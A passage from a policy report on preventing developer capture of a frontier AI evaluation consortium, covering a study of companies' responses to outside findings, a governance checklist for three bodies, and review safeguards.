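Anonymizing files is difficult in a field with so few developers. For example, a request that mentions a very large computing cluster is very unlikely to come from a company with 30 employees. After deciding each case, the outsiders should guess whether the member was large or small. If they usually guess correctly, they may share the consortium's bias, and the reviewer should give their decisions less weight.

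### Whether anything changed after a finding

A consortium could treat every request fairly and still achieve little if developers ignored its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three colleagues, November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies act on outside evaluators' findings.

Researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks.

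They then looked for a response to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

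The 86% may overstate the share of dangers that companies left alone, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. A developer might have good reason to keep quiet, since describing a new safeguard can help people get around it. If companies had quietly made suitable changes after half of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Public records are not enough to tell how close that is to the actual rate.

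The study covered only published reports, so it would have missed any unpublished flaw that a developer fixed during confidential testing and any confidential warning that a developer ignored. Whether a response was "proportionate" is also a matter of judgment, so other researchers might have classified some responses differently.

The study is therefore good evidence that the public usually can't verify a response, but much weaker evidence that companies don't respond. The Belfer Center researchers draw a similarly careful conclusion. They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test whether those procedures would work for AI.

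A consortium can count the quiet fixes because its staff can see confidential records. It could number each serious finding and require the developer to accept or dispute it within 20 business days. An accepted finding would stay open until another evaluator had retested the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR such a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. The consortium could then publish how many findings remained open for each developer without revealing dangerous details.

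This register would also help a reviewer tell a stubborn developer from a captured consortium. The consortium is doing its job if it keeps reporting a flaw as open when the developer refuses to fix it. It is a sign of capture if staff mark flaws as fixed without a retest and do so mainly for large members.

### Three bodies on one checklist

Anyone can check for the same concerns without statistics by asking seven questions: who writes the rules, who votes, who pays, who assigns the testers, who controls publication, what a member loses by leaving, and who hears appeals. The table applies these questions to NIST's consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). "Unknown" means only that this report does not establish the answer, and the organization may still have a good rule.

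| | NIST consortium | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | NIST brings members together to develop methods; who writes the drafts is unknown | Its guidance draws on member firms' practices | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are drawing up the plan |
| Votes | Unknown | One board member from each of six firms and no outsiders in the 2025 annual report; voting rule unknown | Unknown; membership undecided when reported |
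| Money | Unknown | Member fees; each firm's share unknown | Unknown |
| Assignment of testers | Doesn't evaluate commercial products, according to one member | Workstreams don't include testing members' models | Would certify auditors; who would assign them is unknown |
| Publication | Unknown | Publishes guidance; who can block it is unknown | Would write rules for incident reports; control of test results unknown |
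| Exit | Unknown | Members commit to at least three years of funding; penalty for leaving early unknown | Unknown |
| Appeal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Forum's entry on authorship reflects the Frontier Model Forum's (2025) report on third-party assessments, which outlines how its member firms approach such assessments "where appropriate". The report is useful because the firms know what is practical. But an evaluator that wanted more access than the firms usually give would need a standard from someone else.

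Developers clearly control the Forum, but this doesn't show that they have captured it. A reviewer would have to show that its decisions had moved away from its stated purpose of promoting AI safety. The greater risk is that a government might adopt the Forum's guidance as if a neutral organization had written it.

SAFA is still a plan, so it has several open questions that its founders can answer before it opens. A written appeal procedure would be easy to add now, but harder after the first developer had lost a dispute. But setting up another organization may not help by itself. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern without solving the underlying problem.

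The most important question for NIST's consortium is probably who drafts its methods. If Congress or a large insurer made those methods compulsory, a reviewer should repeat the whole checklist.

### What to do when the signs appear

An outside review should take place every two years even if nobody complains, so that starting one doesn't imply an accusation. Two independent board members, two developers or any accredited evaluator could ask for an earlier review by identifying a suspicious pattern in the records. The reviewer would have 60 business days to publish a conclusion.

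While the review is under way, the consortium might have to suspend the disputed rule. If the rule relaxed a test, the consortium can simply restore the old test. The decision is harder if the complaint is that large developers introduced an expensive test to burden their rivals, because suspending that test could let a dangerous model through, whatever their motives were.

A consortium could keep such a test in force and pay small developers' costs until the review ends. If two small developers each needed a $5 million test before then, the invented consortium would spend $10 million, a tenth of its budget. That expense is a strong reason to finish the review on time.

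A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the board renews it, which can stop a favor from becoming permanent. If a large developer got a test relaxed because the equipment was unreliable, it would have to show a year later that the problem still existed. Individual exceptions could expire after six months.

The same clause would be dangerous if it applied to the tests. Under the two majorities proposed earlier, five of the eight developers must approve a rule, so the three large developers and one small one could abolish any expiring test by refusing to renew it. Tests should have a review date but stay in force until the board adopts a replacement.

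Test results also need an expiry date, because an old result may be of little use once a model has new tools or people have found new ways around its safeguards. None of the 20 reports in *Audit Cards* explicitly stated when its findings would become obsolete.

If two reviews in a row find the same favoritism, or the board refuses to correct it, the consortium should replace the board. The academies, governments and public-interest groups that nominated the independents could recall them if two of the three groups agreed. They could replace four of the seven immediately and the other three after six months, so that some experience remained. The board shouldn't relax any test in the meantime.

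Replacing the developers' representatives would achieve less, because the new ones would work for the same companies. If those companies keep getting their way through the voting rules or their control of funding, the consortium has to change those arrangements too. If it refuses, governments and customers can stop relying on its results without the board's permission, which would make the consortium less valuable to control.

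### How a powerful member could steer the review

A large developer that can influence a consortium's tests may also be able to influence any review of the consortium. It might start by recommending a respected reviewer that depends on the same funders as the evaluators under review.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* shows why this could easily happen. It traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models' abilities and risks. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, several developers used the same ones, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The funding was also more concentrated among a small set of sources than chance would explain. The paper includes only ties that evaluators and funders disclosed, so there may be others.

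A safer choice would be a reviewer from outside the field, such as a retired judge working with a statistician and a technical adviser. The nominating groups should choose the reviewer, and the consortium should set aside the fee before anyone knows which member will come under suspicion. Governments have shown some interest in this sort of oversight; Stan reports that on September 22, 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

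The developer might next try to limit the review to whether the consortium followed its own rules. Such a review would have cleared Allied Tube, which literally complied with the rules when it packed the vote on plastic conduit. The reviewer's instructions should therefore require comparing the consortium's conduct with its written purpose. They should also allow the reviewer to demand drafts and private correspondence, since ASME's internal investigation of the boiler affair cleared everyone without discovering who had helped write the letter of inquiry.

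A member that knows the statistical test in advance can distort the data. Suppose the large developers in the earlier example also file 20 trivial requests that they expect the consortium to refuse. Their success rate falls from 18 of 20 to 18 of 40, and the p-value rises from 0.0002 to about 0.40, although they keep all 18 valuable exceptions. A reviewer can detect this by recording the value of each exception, for example in days of testing avoided, and by analyzing the important requests separately.

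A developer can also delay a review by delivering 50,000 pages in the last week or claiming that lawyers must check every message. The reviewer should be able to publish on time, list what the developer failed to provide, and explain which conclusions this prevented. Otherwise, a member with many lawyers could postpone an unwelcome result indefinitely.

Large members could also use the review against a consortium that is working well. A developer facing a strict new test could accuse the test's supporters of capture and ask for its suspension just before a release. A complaint alone should therefore never suspend a test. The developer should have to show the reviewer evidence that the test doesn't measure the danger it is supposed to, and should still have to take the test while the reviewer considers that evidence.
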